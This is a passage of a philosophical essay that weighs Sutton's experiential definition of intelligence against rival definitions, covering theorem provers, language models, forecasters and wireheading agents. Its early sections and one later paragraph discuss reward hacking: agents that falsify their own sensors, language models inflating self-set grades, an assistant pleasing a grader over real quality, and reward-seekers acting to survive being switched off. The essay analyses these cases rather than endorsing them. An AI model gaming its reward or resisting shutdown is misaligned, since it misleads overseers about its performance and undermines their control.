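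Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. About 55% said the stranger should choose the machine, compared with 16% who would plug themselves in in Nozick's version. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers attributes 12 of the roughly 40 percentage points between these results to neutralising the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other irrelevant factors.

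Relationships also affect people's answers. In a newer survey in the same slides, 42% said they should accept a place in a machine, and 68% said so in a version where all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

In most of these scenarios the machine also offers a more enjoyable life, so someone could value reality and still choose the machine. In Rowland's version the two lives are equally happy, and 73 of 81 participants said a stranger should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants had no option to say the lives were equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 gave an explanation suggesting they would have chosen that option.

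De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias and risk aversion may influence people's decisions. Both probably do, but Weijers's figures suggest that status quo bias explains less than a third of the shift, and Rowland's figures suggest that many people care about reality even when it brings no extra happiness.

### Whether such an agent is intelligent

A defender of the definition can say that a wireheading agent may be very intelligent but have a poor goal. This is convincing for the agent that Cohen and colleagues describe, which has to understand cameras, run experiments and outwit people. It is much less convincing for the agent in C with the sensor buttons, but that agent doesn't have to count as very intelligent under the definition. Finding the button that makes the sensor report "on" is no harder than finding the button that turns on the lamp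 in A, and a simple program could do either.

Accepting this reply means accepting that intelligence, on this definition, needn't achieve anything outside the agent. It also means that an agent's reward can be a misleading measure of its intelligence. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) studied language models that grade their own work. Metoyer reports that the models inflated their grades when those grades set the reward. Anyone who measured the models' intelligence by that reward would overestimate it.

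Another defence is that control over inputs alone is fragile. Everitt and colleagues mention experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains, and pressed it so much that they forgot to eat and sleep. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step from its delusion box but ignores the world outside, and after each step there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off. Its expected total reward is 100. A second agent earns only 0.9 per step because it puts some effort into keeping watch, but this reduces the risk to 0.1%, so its expected total is 900. Over the long run, the agent that keeps track of the world therefore scores higher under the definition.

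The result depends on how much weight the agent gives to future reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the first agent's expected reward is about 9.17 and the second's is about 8.92, so ignoring the world becomes the better policy. If nobody could switch the agent off, keeping watch would not increase its reward.

Some agents can tamper with their inputs and still observe the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, but the reward-seeking agent can change its reward and leave its other inputs alone. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reward-seeking agent would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. So on the fragility reply, a capable wireheader has a reason to understand the world, but only as far as the world might threaten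 it or help protect it.

The remaining option is to judge success by the state of the world, as definitions of intelligence as steering the world do. An agent that made its sensor report "on" without lighting the lamp would then get no credit. Hibbard proposed a similar solution for designing agents, in which the agent values states of the world as represented in its own model, so it gains nothing by falsifying its observations. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he accepts that this requires an accurate model, but answers that an agent without one has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

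This option gives up a central claim of the experiential definition, because an agent scored by the inner reward is no longer scored only on its own experience. A defender of the definition could instead test more predictions, including what the agent would see if it stopped using the sensor buttons. An agent that had forgotten about the coin would do badly on that test, but an agent that knew all about the coin and still preferred to make its sensor report "on" would not. To count that preference as a failure, we have to care about the lamp itself, and nothing in the agent's experience requires us to.

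## Whether the definition is too narrow: mathematics, language models and passive predictors

The experiential definition counts an agent's ability to fool its own light sensor as some intelligence, but it may underrate systems that most people would call intelligent. A program that proves theorems may have no camera or motors. A language model gets most of its knowledge from people's writing, and a forecaster could predict everything correctly without affecting what happens.

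The definition excludes any system that receives no signals or sends none, because such a system has no experience to predict or control. Excluding a capable system would be hard to defend, but giving it a low score may be right.

### A theorem about matrices

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof about the fastest possible way to multiply two matrices, which are grids of numbers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the background. For matrices with n rows and n columns, the obvious method takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had reached 2.371. Many researchers expected the limit to be 2, because any method has to produce all n² entries of the answer.

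The new proof shows that the limit is exactly 9/4. If n is 10,000, any method needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, or five for every entry in the answer. The obvious method uses a trillion. The proof shows that a faster method could be used to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. Companion papers prove that these networks can't shrink below a certain size, so there is no faster method. OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that an outside rebuild of the Lean proof passed two separate checkers.

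Most people would agree that finding this proof takes intelligence. But Sutton's slides exclude mathematics from world knowledge because it isn't about this world in particular. If the theorem isn't about anyone's experience, it is unclear why discovering it should count as predicting or controlling experience.

Mathematics can still help an agent predict. In lamp world D, where button 1 toggles the light, an agent that understands odd and even numbers knows that a light that starts off will be on after 1,000,001 presses. The arithmetic is just as true in C, where a coin sets the light, but it doesn't help the agent predict the light. An agent that knows the matrix theorem can also predict that nobody will find a method for n = 10,000 that uses only 400 million multiplications and divisions. That is a very small improvement in prediction for such a large discovery, and Maier notes that the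 theorem won't change practical computing. If theorems counted only for the predictions they improve, the definition would badly undervalue mathematics.

### Proving as a kind of experience

The definition fits mathematics better when applied to the activity of proving rather than to the finished theorem. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) use the program AlphaProof as an early example of AI that learns from its own experience. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, and became the first program to achieve a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

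This interaction can be described in the terms of reinforcement learning. The observation is what remains to be proved, the action is the next step of the proof, and the proving system responds by accepting or rejecting the step. Finishing the proof can earn a reward. A log of these observations, actions, responses and rewards would be experience in the same sense as a robot's log.

Sutton thinks mathematics differs from the physical world because the agent doesn't have to learn the consequences of its actions. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he called it "more like standard planning" for this reason. He told Sequoia Capital that the same is true of Go, where the rules determine what each move does, just as Lean determines what each step does to a proof. A theorem prover could therefore predict the next observation perfectly before it had learned anything.

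Predicting further ahead is much harder. If a proof needs 20 steps and there are 10 options for each, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer that checked a million per second would need about 3 million years. If the program could always pick out the two most promising steps, it would have only about a million sequences to check, which would take about a second. The valuable prediction is therefore whether an unfinished proof is likely to lead to a finished one. We can write this as a general value function with a final amount of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A program that predicts this well and uses the predictions to finish proofs is controlling its experience, so the definition includes it.

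### Whether "experience" now covers everything

Critics can reply that if messages from a proof checker count as experience, then almost anything does. In his slides, Sutton quotes a 1980 textbook's list of what AI systems could do, such as diagnosing diseases and solving differential equations, and says these early systems "did not involve experience". This makes the reply harder to dismiss, because it isn't obvious why solving an equation should involve no experience when proving a theorem does.

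AlphaProof differs from those systems because it tried steps, received the results and learned from them. But whether this counts as experience depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. If we count the proof checker as part of the program, the only input is the problem and the only output is the proof. The program then has almost no experience, though it runs the same search and finds the same proofs. The distinction between learning with and without experience is therefore useful for describing how a system learns, but we can't use it to decide whether the system is intelligent.

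Testing the program in different worlds with a fixed reward avoids this difficulty. In an exam world, the math problem is an observation, the proof is an action, and a correct proof earns a reward. The program scores the same wherever its checker is. An equation solver from 1980 also gets some credit, but less because it solves fewer problems.

"Experience" is a broad term on this reading, but it already covered thermostats. It still excludes a textbook, which contains a lot of mathematics but doesn't respond to anything. The definition distinguishes between systems mainly by their scores, and a thermostat's score will be far lower than AlphaProof's.

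A program that could only prove theorems would still score poorly across a wide range of worlds, as Deep Blue did in Legg and Hutter's ranking. This is reasonable for a measure of general intelligence. Someone who thinks that great mathematics shows more intelligence than finding one's way around a house can give more weight to worlds that reward proofs. They would then disagree only about the weights, and the definition isn't too narrow to include mathematics.

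### What people say and what happens

When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sutton on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, they disagreed about what large language models learn. These models learn by predicting the next token, or short piece of text, in a large collection of writing. Patel argued that imitating so much text requires building a model of the world. Sutton answered that the people who wrote the text have such a model, and that a system that imitates them can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

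These two things can differ. Suppose 30% of dropped glasses break, but 90% of the dropped glasses in written stories do, because people seldom write about the ones that survive. A model that learned only from the stories would expect 90% of dropped glasses to break. An agent that dropped a hundred glasses would find that the rate is about 30%.

But people also write down test results and complain about misleading stories, and a model that has read those too may give the right answer about glasses without having dropped one. The problem is more serious where the writers themselves were wrong. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and they argue that people moved on from such ideas by interacting with the world.

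Patel also pointed out that a language model will predict what the user is likely to say next if asked. Sutton replied that this isn't a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model won't be surprised if something else happens and won't change as a result.

"Surprise" can mean that an outcome had a low probability under a model's predictions, or that the outcome changed the model. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives the user's actual reply a probability of 1 in 1,024, the reply carries 10 bits of surprise in the first sense. But the reply doesn't normally change the model's weights, the stored numbers that contain what it has learned. Sutton's point, which he repeated to Sequoia Capital in 2026, is about the weights. His co-founder Khurram Javed mentioned an exception in which the code editor Cursor updated its autocomplete model using batches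 of data from many users.

The definition doesn't require an agent's weights to change. The learner in the lamp worlds follows one fixed rule, but the rule takes account of what happened earlier, so the learner can work out which world it is in. A language model can do something similar with its context, the text available to it. Patel's example was a model that abandons a failing approach to a maths problem and tries another. In a footnote to their definition of reinforcement learning, Silver and Sutton also allow an agent to adapt by any means, including "in-context based on feedback from the environment".

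An assistant that works with the same client for years will still eventually run out of room in its context for everything it has seen. If it can't store the rest elsewhere, it will predict the client's wishes less well than an assistant that keeps learning. This justifies giving models with fixed weights a lower score, but not excluding them from the definition.

### Predicting the next token as a goal

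Sutton also told Patel that language models have no goals. Patel suggested that their goal was to predict the next token. Sutton rejected this because predicting a token doesn't influence it, and added that the next token is what the model should output, not how the world will respond.

When a language model trains on text, the next token is an observation, because someone else has already written it. During a conversation, the model produces the next token itself, so that token is an action and the user's reply is the observation. The model has learned to predict other people's words and uses those predictions to choose its own.

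Patel gave a fuller reply the following month in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He argued that imitation is just reinforcement learning over a very short period. Each episode lasts one token, and the model receives more reward for predicting that token better.

This is a legitimate way to describe the training, and Patel is right that the model has something to maximise. Legg and Hutter's coin-guessing game is the same kind of world. But Sutton is right that the model can't influence what it is predicting. The next token in the text stays the same whatever the model guesses, so the model's empowerment over the text is 0 bits, as in lamp world B.

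Patel's better argument is that learning from text prepares a model to learn from results. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write whole applications. Patel says they couldn't have done this without first training the models on human writing. He compares AlphaGo, which began with human games of Go, with AlphaZero, which learned without them and was better, though both were superhuman.

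Patel adds that people who refuse to call a language model's knowledge a "world model" are defining the term by how the model was built rather than by what it can do. This is a strong point against using the experiential definition to exclude language models, because that definition is about an ability. A correct prediction about a dropped glass counts whether the system learned it from a book or by dropping glasses.

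Patel concedes that current methods learn slowly, depend on a limited supply of human data and don't support continual learning. If a model's only reward is a success-or-failure signal at the end of a task, that signal carries at most 1 bit of information, even if the task took tens of thousands of tokens. It carries a full bit only if success and failure were equally likely. For a task the model completes once in a thousand attempts, the average is about 0.01 bits. Sutton answers that an agent should learn from all its sensations, not just its reward, by building a model of what its actions do. He and Patel largely agree on this.

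### A quarter of intelligence

In 2025 Sutton told Patel that a system without goals is just a behaving system and isn't intelligent. He also described language as a small veneer on top of what people share with squirrels. But in 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that language models were an amazing scientific breakthrough, and that fluent use of language was "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

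Sutton gave no calculation for this figure, and it can't be derived from the experiential definition, which doesn't divide intelligence into parts such as language and movement. But it is better to credit language models with some intelligence than with none. Even a chatbot that has learned only from text receives messages and sends replies. It can also influence what it observes, since a yes-or-no question usually gets a yes or a no.

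To score such a chatbot, we would have to give it a reward. We could describe its buttons in words, report the light after each press and tell it that every step with the light on earns a point. It would deserve the same credit as any other agent if it worked out which lamp world it was in, but a low score if it only imitated what people usually write about lamps. The definition therefore includes models trained on text, though we would have to test them to find out how well they do.

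### Language models that act

Many current AI agents contain a language model but do more than continue a text. Silver and Sutton describe systems that run code and observe what happens, or operate a computer through the same interface as a person. Suppose such an agent has to fix a program that fails three of its ten tests. It edits the code, runs the tests again and sees that one still fails, so it makes another change. It earns a reward when all ten pass. To do this efficiently, it has to predict what each change will do. The agent has observations, actions and reward, so the definition clearly includes it.

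Sutton made a similar distinction in a talk reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He argued that ordinary generative AI produces variations but can't tell which are good. But he listed AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code among the systems capable of "true creativity and true discovery". A proof checker or a set of tests gives these systems the evaluation that a plain language model lacks.

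In July 2026, Sutton told reporters that the industry's eight-year focus on human data had disappointed him, but that the arrival of agents had reopened the path of learning from experience (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, in the Chinese news outlet Yicai).

The definition is broader than the research programme in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. If an assistant suggests a cake recipe, a grounded reward might come from someone who has eaten the cake. They argue that if the reward came from an expert who only read the recipe, the assistant could never discover a good cake that the expert underrates. The experiential definition counts both rewards as experience. An assistant that learns to please the expert is controlling its reward, even if its cakes taste bad.

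### A forecaster that never acts

A pure forecaster would receive signals and predict them, but nothing it did would affect what happened next. Real weather forecasts, by contrast, affect the world because people act on them. Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, describes Solomonoff induction, the ideal pure forecaster, as a theory of agents that predict at least as well as any other computational agent could.

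Sutton told Patel that we can't say a system has a goal if it only predicts accurately. McCarthy's definition, which Sutton prefers, requires a goal, so such a forecaster has no intelligence under it. The experiential definition is less clear because it doesn't specify how to combine prediction and control. If the forecaster scores 1 for prediction and 0 for control, its intelligence could be 1/2 (the average) or 0 (the product).

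Suppose the forecaster has watched someone press buttons at random in lamp world A, and has learned that the light comes on after button 1 and goes off after button 2. If we now give it the buttons, it needs only one more rule to control the light, which is to press whichever button it expects to bring more reward. The forecaster was already close to being a good agent, and its lack of buttons was much like the mathematician's paralysis.

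But watching can also mislead the forecaster. Suppose it watches lamp world C instead, where the buttons do nothing. The person at the buttons secretly knows how each coin toss will land, and presses button 1 before the light is on and button 2 before it is off. The forecaster sees the same pattern as in A, so it predicts every light correctly. But when it takes over the buttons, it predicts that button 1 will keep the light on and is wrong half the time.

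This can also happen outside the lamp worlds. If doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, a forecaster may correctly predict that patients who receive it are more likely to die. It could then wrongly conclude that withholding the drug would save lives. The theorems on world models don't rule this out, because they concern agents that can already achieve goals or make good decisions after the world changes.

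A low score is therefore correct for a forecaster that predicts what it will see but can't predict the effects of its own actions. A forecaster that can predict both will score well once we give it buttons to press. The low score is a flaw in the definition only if prediction alone is enough for intelligence. Tjøstheim and Stephens come close to this view, but they also value predictions for helping an organism choose what to do.

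### Minds far beyond ours

Goertzel accepts that prediction and reward are closely related to intelligence in everyday human and animal life. He has himself defined intelligence in terms of using resources efficiently to achieve rewards. But he thinks other concepts might matter more for minds vastly more intelligent than ours.

Goertzel suggests that such minds might perceive time very differently, so that predicting the future would be only partly relevant to them. He also suggests that pursuing reward might be a habit of early minds that live with scarcity. As an alternative, he offers the ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which seems intelligent but is hard to describe as maximising a reward. He calls these thoughts speculative, but says that applying the mathematics of prediction and reward to real intelligence is speculative too.

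The objection about time is weaker than it looks. A mind might not feel time passing, but if it sends a command to a spacecraft near Mars, the reply can't arrive until minutes later. Its signals therefore have an order, and it can predict the reply correctly or incorrectly. The definition would exclude a mind whose signals had no order, but it is hard to see how such a mind could act in the physical world.

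Goertzel's point about reward is harder to answer. Reward doesn't require scarcity, because a mind with unlimited resources could still prefer some outcomes to others. But a mind might have no preferences that a single number could represent, or none at all. We could still score such a mind's predictions, but we would have no standard for judging its control. If the ocean in *Solaris* is like this, we can't use the definition to measure how intelligent it is, which would be a limitation of the definition.

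Goertzel also quotes a comment by Matt Mahoney that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed the human brain in knowledge and computing power. Mahoney doubts that any of them, except perhaps evolution, can be modelled as a reinforcement learner. He also doubts that their intelligence is related to prediction.

Evolution is the best of these examples. It has produced eyes and wings without predicting that they would be useful, by generating variations and keeping those that survived. Under the definition, it would get little or no credit for prediction, and people disagree about whether it is intelligent. The internet has no obvious reward, and much of what seems intelligent about it comes from the people and programs that use it. Humanity fits Mahoney's description less well. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, and vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox, so people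 working together predict and control what happens to them. But humanity has no single stream of observations and no agreed reward, so the definition can be applied only after someone decides which signals belong to humanity and what counts as success.

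## How other definitions of intelligence compare

Carnap's test is whether a definition is more satisfactory than its competitors, and the experiential definition has many. They differ on whether to measure success in the agent's signals or in the world, whether to credit performance or learning, and whether to include limited resources such as time and energy.

### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. Similarly, the stock market predicts share prices and the chess program Stockfish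 steers chessboards towards checkmate, though neither resembles a brain.

Steering is much like control, but Yudkowsky and Soares stress that prediction, unlike steering, has an objective score. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue. If we score it by the probability it gave to what happened, it does best by exaggerating. A claim of 100% scores 0.8 on average, while the honest answer scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If we use the logarithm of that probability instead, the honest answer does best. In bits, it averages −0.72, while a claim of 90% averages −0.79 and a claim of 100% risks an infinitely bad score. Other scoring rules also reward honesty, but the logarithm is the only one that gives the same total whether we treat the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two.

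Logarithmic scoring helps the experiential definition, which doesn't specify how to score a near miss. But it doesn't determine which questions to ask. A weather model and the stock market could each do very well on their own questions, and logarithmic scoring provides no way to decide which set of questions matters more.

No goal is objectively the right one to steer toward. Good predictors with the same information tend to agree, but two equally skilled generals may fight on opposite sides of a war. To judge the generals' skill, we have to know what each is trying to achieve. The experiential definition sets the goal in advance as reward, while Yudkowsky and Soares leave it open.

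Yudkowsky and Soares also give a new reason for keeping prediction and steering together. The theorems on world models show that an agent pursuing many goals needs to predict what its actions would do. Yudkowsky and Soares add that good prediction can also require steering. A physicist who wants to predict something may have to build an apparatus, realise halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Choosing what to think about next is also a form of steering.

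The definition closest in wording comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, who in 2025 described intelligence as the ability to model, predict and influence one's future. An agent's future includes more than the signals it will receive. For example, if someone is going to switch a robot off without warning, that event is part of the robot's future, although the robot will never observe it. Including the word "model" may make less difference, because the theorems on world models suggest that an agent with enough influence over its future needs a model anyway.

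### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang wants to separate intelligence from ordinary computation. A program that sorts a list follows a fixed procedure already worked out by someone else, and few people would call it intelligent. People often have to act without knowing such a procedure or without having time to carry it out.

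"Insufficient" here means that the system has limited speed and memory, that new tasks can arrive at any moment with time pressure, and that those tasks can be about anything. Sutton's big world hypothesis similarly implies that every agent's knowledge will fall short, but he treats this as a fact about agents, not as part of the definition of intelligence.

Wang treats adaptation as an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose an agent in lamp world A has learned that button 1 turns the light on, and someone secretly swaps the buttons overnight. The next morning the agent presses button 1 and the light stays off. By Wang's standard the press was still adaptive, because it made sense given the agent's past experience. Under the experiential definition it counts as a wrong prediction and a lost reward, although such bad luck should average out over many worlds.

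Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, largely agree with Wang but describe two kinds of intelligent system that his definition might miss. A "resilient expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the sun, the polarisation of light and a record of their own movements. A "fragile genius" is the reverse, like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably get food or clothes. Wang can answer that a bee's resources are insufficient overall, even if they suffice for navigation. The composer is a harder case, because the symphonies seem to show intelligence however well the composer copes with shortages. Crosby and Shevlin suggest giving success at complex tasks a larger role, which would bring Wang's definition closer to the experiential one.

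### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or extra practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. He also separates the intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces, so if a training algorithm produces a network that plays one game, any intelligence belongs to the algorithm.

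Chollet's formula gives the system a score for each task and averages the scores. Each score is the value we place on the task, times the level of skill, times

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

If training can go in several ways, the formula weights each successful way by its probability, so a system that often fails to learn gets a lower score. The three quantities in the fraction all refer to the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

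- Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program that we couldn't derive from the system's starting state and the shortest program that did perfectly in training.
- Prior knowledge is the share that the system's starting state already supplies.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, divided by the program's length. Noise doesn't count, and neither does repeating something the system has already learned.

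Suppose the shortest successful program is 100 bits long and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Two systems each start with 20 of those bits. One needs another 30 bits of experience, so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The other learns more slowly and needs 80 bits, so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. If they reach the same skill, the faster learner gets twice the score.

A task has high generalisation difficulty if the simplest solution that works in training fails later. In Chollet's example, the training examples are two points on a line, −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly.

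In the lamp worlds, Chollet's definition gives no credit to the agent that always presses button 1, even though it earns the full reward in A, because its design already contains the whole solution. Surprisingly, the learner, which finds out whether it is in A or D, also gets almost no credit if the wiring is the same in training and in the test, because whatever worked in training still works. The experiential definition ranks the learner first.

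In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) criticises the mathematics of Chollet's definition. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, just as Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the reference machine. If the two lengths that determine generalisation difficulty are 1 and 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that adds a million to both, it is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1. No program can even approximate these lengths within a fixed error. Gurevich still thinks that Chollet's idea doesn't depend on the formula. He also reports that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to.

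In practice, researchers use simpler scores. In Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the test-taker sees a few examples of one grid turning into another and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that AI models have nearly saturated the original version, and asks whether they have learned rules that they can reuse in closely related problems. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an interactive version, in which the test-taker has to discover both the goal and what its actions do. The score for each level is the square of the test-taker's efficiency compared with a human baseline, so an AI system that needs 40 actions when the baseline is 20 gets 25%. The interactive version is close to testing an agent in unfamiliar lamp worlds, except that the actions it uses to experiment count against its efficiency.

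### Benefits, bodies and energy

Chen proposes that intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. In one example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune renting them out. Their predictions are equally good, but the second person benefits more. A lucky gain doesn't count, because the benefit has to come from the prediction.

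Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. Because the agent does the judging, a parent who sacrifices something for their family can still be acting intelligently. Chen also distinguishes quick predictions triggered by an event, as when someone dodges a truck, from "spontaneous" ones made without a trigger, as when someone plans a route. He concludes that commercial AI agents aren't truly intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. This conclusion is hard to accept for an agent that plans a change to a program, runs the tests and revises its plan when a test fails.

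Chen objects to defining intelligence as problem-solving because a person inside a powerful robot would solve more problems without becoming more intelligent. The same example is a problem for his own definition, because the person would also benefit more from the same predictions. Chen needs something like McCarthy's "computational part" to exclude what the robot's strength adds.

*Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* (2025) builds on Tjøstheim and Stephens's account of prediction and treats the body as essential to intelligence. Organisms form general ideas and then have to fit them to particular places, which the paper calls re-concretisation. A crow that hides its food among leaves in a forest may have to use straw and the riverbank when it moves to a river. According to the paper, animals manage this through constant feedback from their senses and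 movements, whereas AI systems trained on fixed data lose detail when they generalise. The paper suggests that AlphaGo's success may reflect the huge amount of experience it gained from self-play rather than anything like human intelligence.

The paper cites ARC as a task that animals and people handle well and language models don't. Models without bodies now score near the maximum on the original ARC, which weakens that evidence. Embodiment is better supported as an explanation of how animals became intelligent than as a requirement for every intelligent system.

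*Intelligence as Useful Structure*, which also defines intelligence by prediction and control, builds in limits on energy, time and memory. Its "usefulness filter" counts only internal information that bears on the system's survival or goal. The paper illustrates this with three agents that each see two random bits, only one of which determines the correct action:

| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Bits erased while learning | Useful bits per erasure | Share of test worlds handled |
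|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 100% |
| Memorises every case | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 54% |
| Memorises the irrelevant bit | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0% |

Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so the number of erasures stands for energy use. The paper assumes how many erasures each design needs, so this is an illustration, not a test. The definition's main advantage over Chollet's is that it scores learning and performance separately. A trained system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency from then on, but it keeps its useful information and can still handle many environments.

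Useful information shares a weakness with predictive information, since both fall to zero for a light that the agent always keeps on. To avoid this, we would have to treat the wiring as the relevant variable instead of the light.

### The same questions for each definition

| Definition | Where we measure success | What earns credit | Are limited resources part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | The agent's signals | Performance | No |
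| McCarthy | The world | Performance | No |
| Legg and Hutter | The reward signal | Performance | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | The world | Performance | No |
| Agüera y Arcas | The agent's future | Performance | No |
| Wang | The agent's past experience | Learning | Yes |
| Chollet | The task's scoring rule | Learning | Only information |
| Chen | The agent's own judgement of outcomes | Performance | No |
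| Embodied predictive control | The organism's needs | Both | Yes |
| *Intelligence as Useful Structure* | A chosen goal or condition for survival | Both, separately | Yes |

Learning can still help under definitions based on performance, since it improves an agent's results in unfamiliar worlds. Legg and Hutter rejected resource limits on principle. Wang quotes them as calling such limits "either superfluous, or wrong", because we don't normally judge something's intelligence by the resources it uses. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and that few people think checking every possibility is an intelligent way to solve a problem.

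*What is intelligence?* (Vastola, 2025) gives a good argument for Wang's side. A book that listed the best response to every possible situation would need no learning or reasoning, but it couldn't fit inside the observable universe. Real agents have to use rules instead of lists because their memory is limited, and they have to revise those rules because their knowledge is limited. Vastola therefore defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals under constraints. This explains why intelligent agents learn and generalise, but one can accept the explanation without making resource limits part of the definition.

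### Six cases

The next table applies the definitions to six systems. The weather model and the chess program no longer learn. The mathematician can't move at all but can still hear and think. The theorem prover keeps learning from its attempts, and the self-deluding agent has found the button that makes its light sensor read "on".

"Narrow" means strong in one field but weak overall. "Partial" means credit for knowledge and prediction but not for the influence the mathematician has lost. In the last column, "same" means as much credit as for lighting a real lamp.

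| Definition | Thermostat | Weather model | Chess program | Paralysed mathematician | Theorem prover | Self-deluding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | Little | Little | Narrow | High | Narrow | Same |
| McCarthy | Little | None | Narrow | High | Narrow | Depends on its goal |
| Legg and Hutter | Little | Little | Narrow | High | Narrow | Same |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Little | Narrow | Narrow | Partial | Narrow | Depends on its goal |
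| Agüera y Arcas | Little | Little | Narrow | Partial | Narrow | Unclear |
| Wang | None | None | None | High | Narrow | Same |
| Chollet | None | None | None | High | Depends on its efficiency | Depends on the scoring rule |
| Chen | None | None | Narrow | Partial | Narrow | Same |
| Embodied predictive control | Little | None | Little | Unclear | Little | Depends on its needs |
| *Intelligence as Useful Structure* | Little | Little | Narrow | Partial | Narrow | Depends on its goal |

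Many of these verdicts are inferences from the definitions' wording. For example, Chen would probably say that the chess program and theorem prover have no intelligence, since he denies that goal-specific AI systems are intelligent. But both predict the results of possible moves and choose the one they rate best, which seems to meet his definition.

The definitions disagree most clearly about the chess program. Yudkowsky and Soares use Stockfish as an example of skilled steering, while Wang considers a constant ability the opposite of intelligence. Chollet would attribute the intelligence to whatever produced the program, including its human developers. The experiential definition agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, though a program that can only play chess will do badly in most other worlds. This seems right, because a chess player who stopped learning today would still be good at chess tomorrow,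 and few people would say the player had lost their intelligence.

The definitions differ on whether prediction alone is enough to make the weather model intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the stock market for predicting prices, so they should also credit a model that predicts rain. McCarthy's definition requires a goal and Chen's requires a benefit, and the model has neither. The experiential definition gives the model a low score, as it does the pure forecaster.

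The mathematician does badly under definitions that count actual influence or benefit. McCarthy's definition gives the most natural answer, because the mathematician's computation is intact. Wang's also works, because it requires only that an agent try to adapt, whether or not it succeeds. The experiential definition gives the same answer if we draw the agent's boundary around the brain.

Measuring success in the world doesn't by itself settle the last case, because the sensor is part of the world too. An agent that makes the sensor read "on" has steered something to where it wanted it. This is a failure only if its goal was to light the lamp. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly note that ending up with pineapple on a pizza is a success for someone who likes it and a mistake for someone who doesn't. Unlike the experiential definition, definitions based on the world can distinguish the lamp from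 the sensor, but someone still has to specify which one matters.

### Chen's verdicts

Chen uses Carnap's four criteria to compare six earlier definitions with his own. These are his main conclusions:

| Intelligence as | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Exact, and useful in human psychology | Excludes animals and infants; AI can train for the test |
| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how researchers test AI | "Complex" is vague; physical strength helps |
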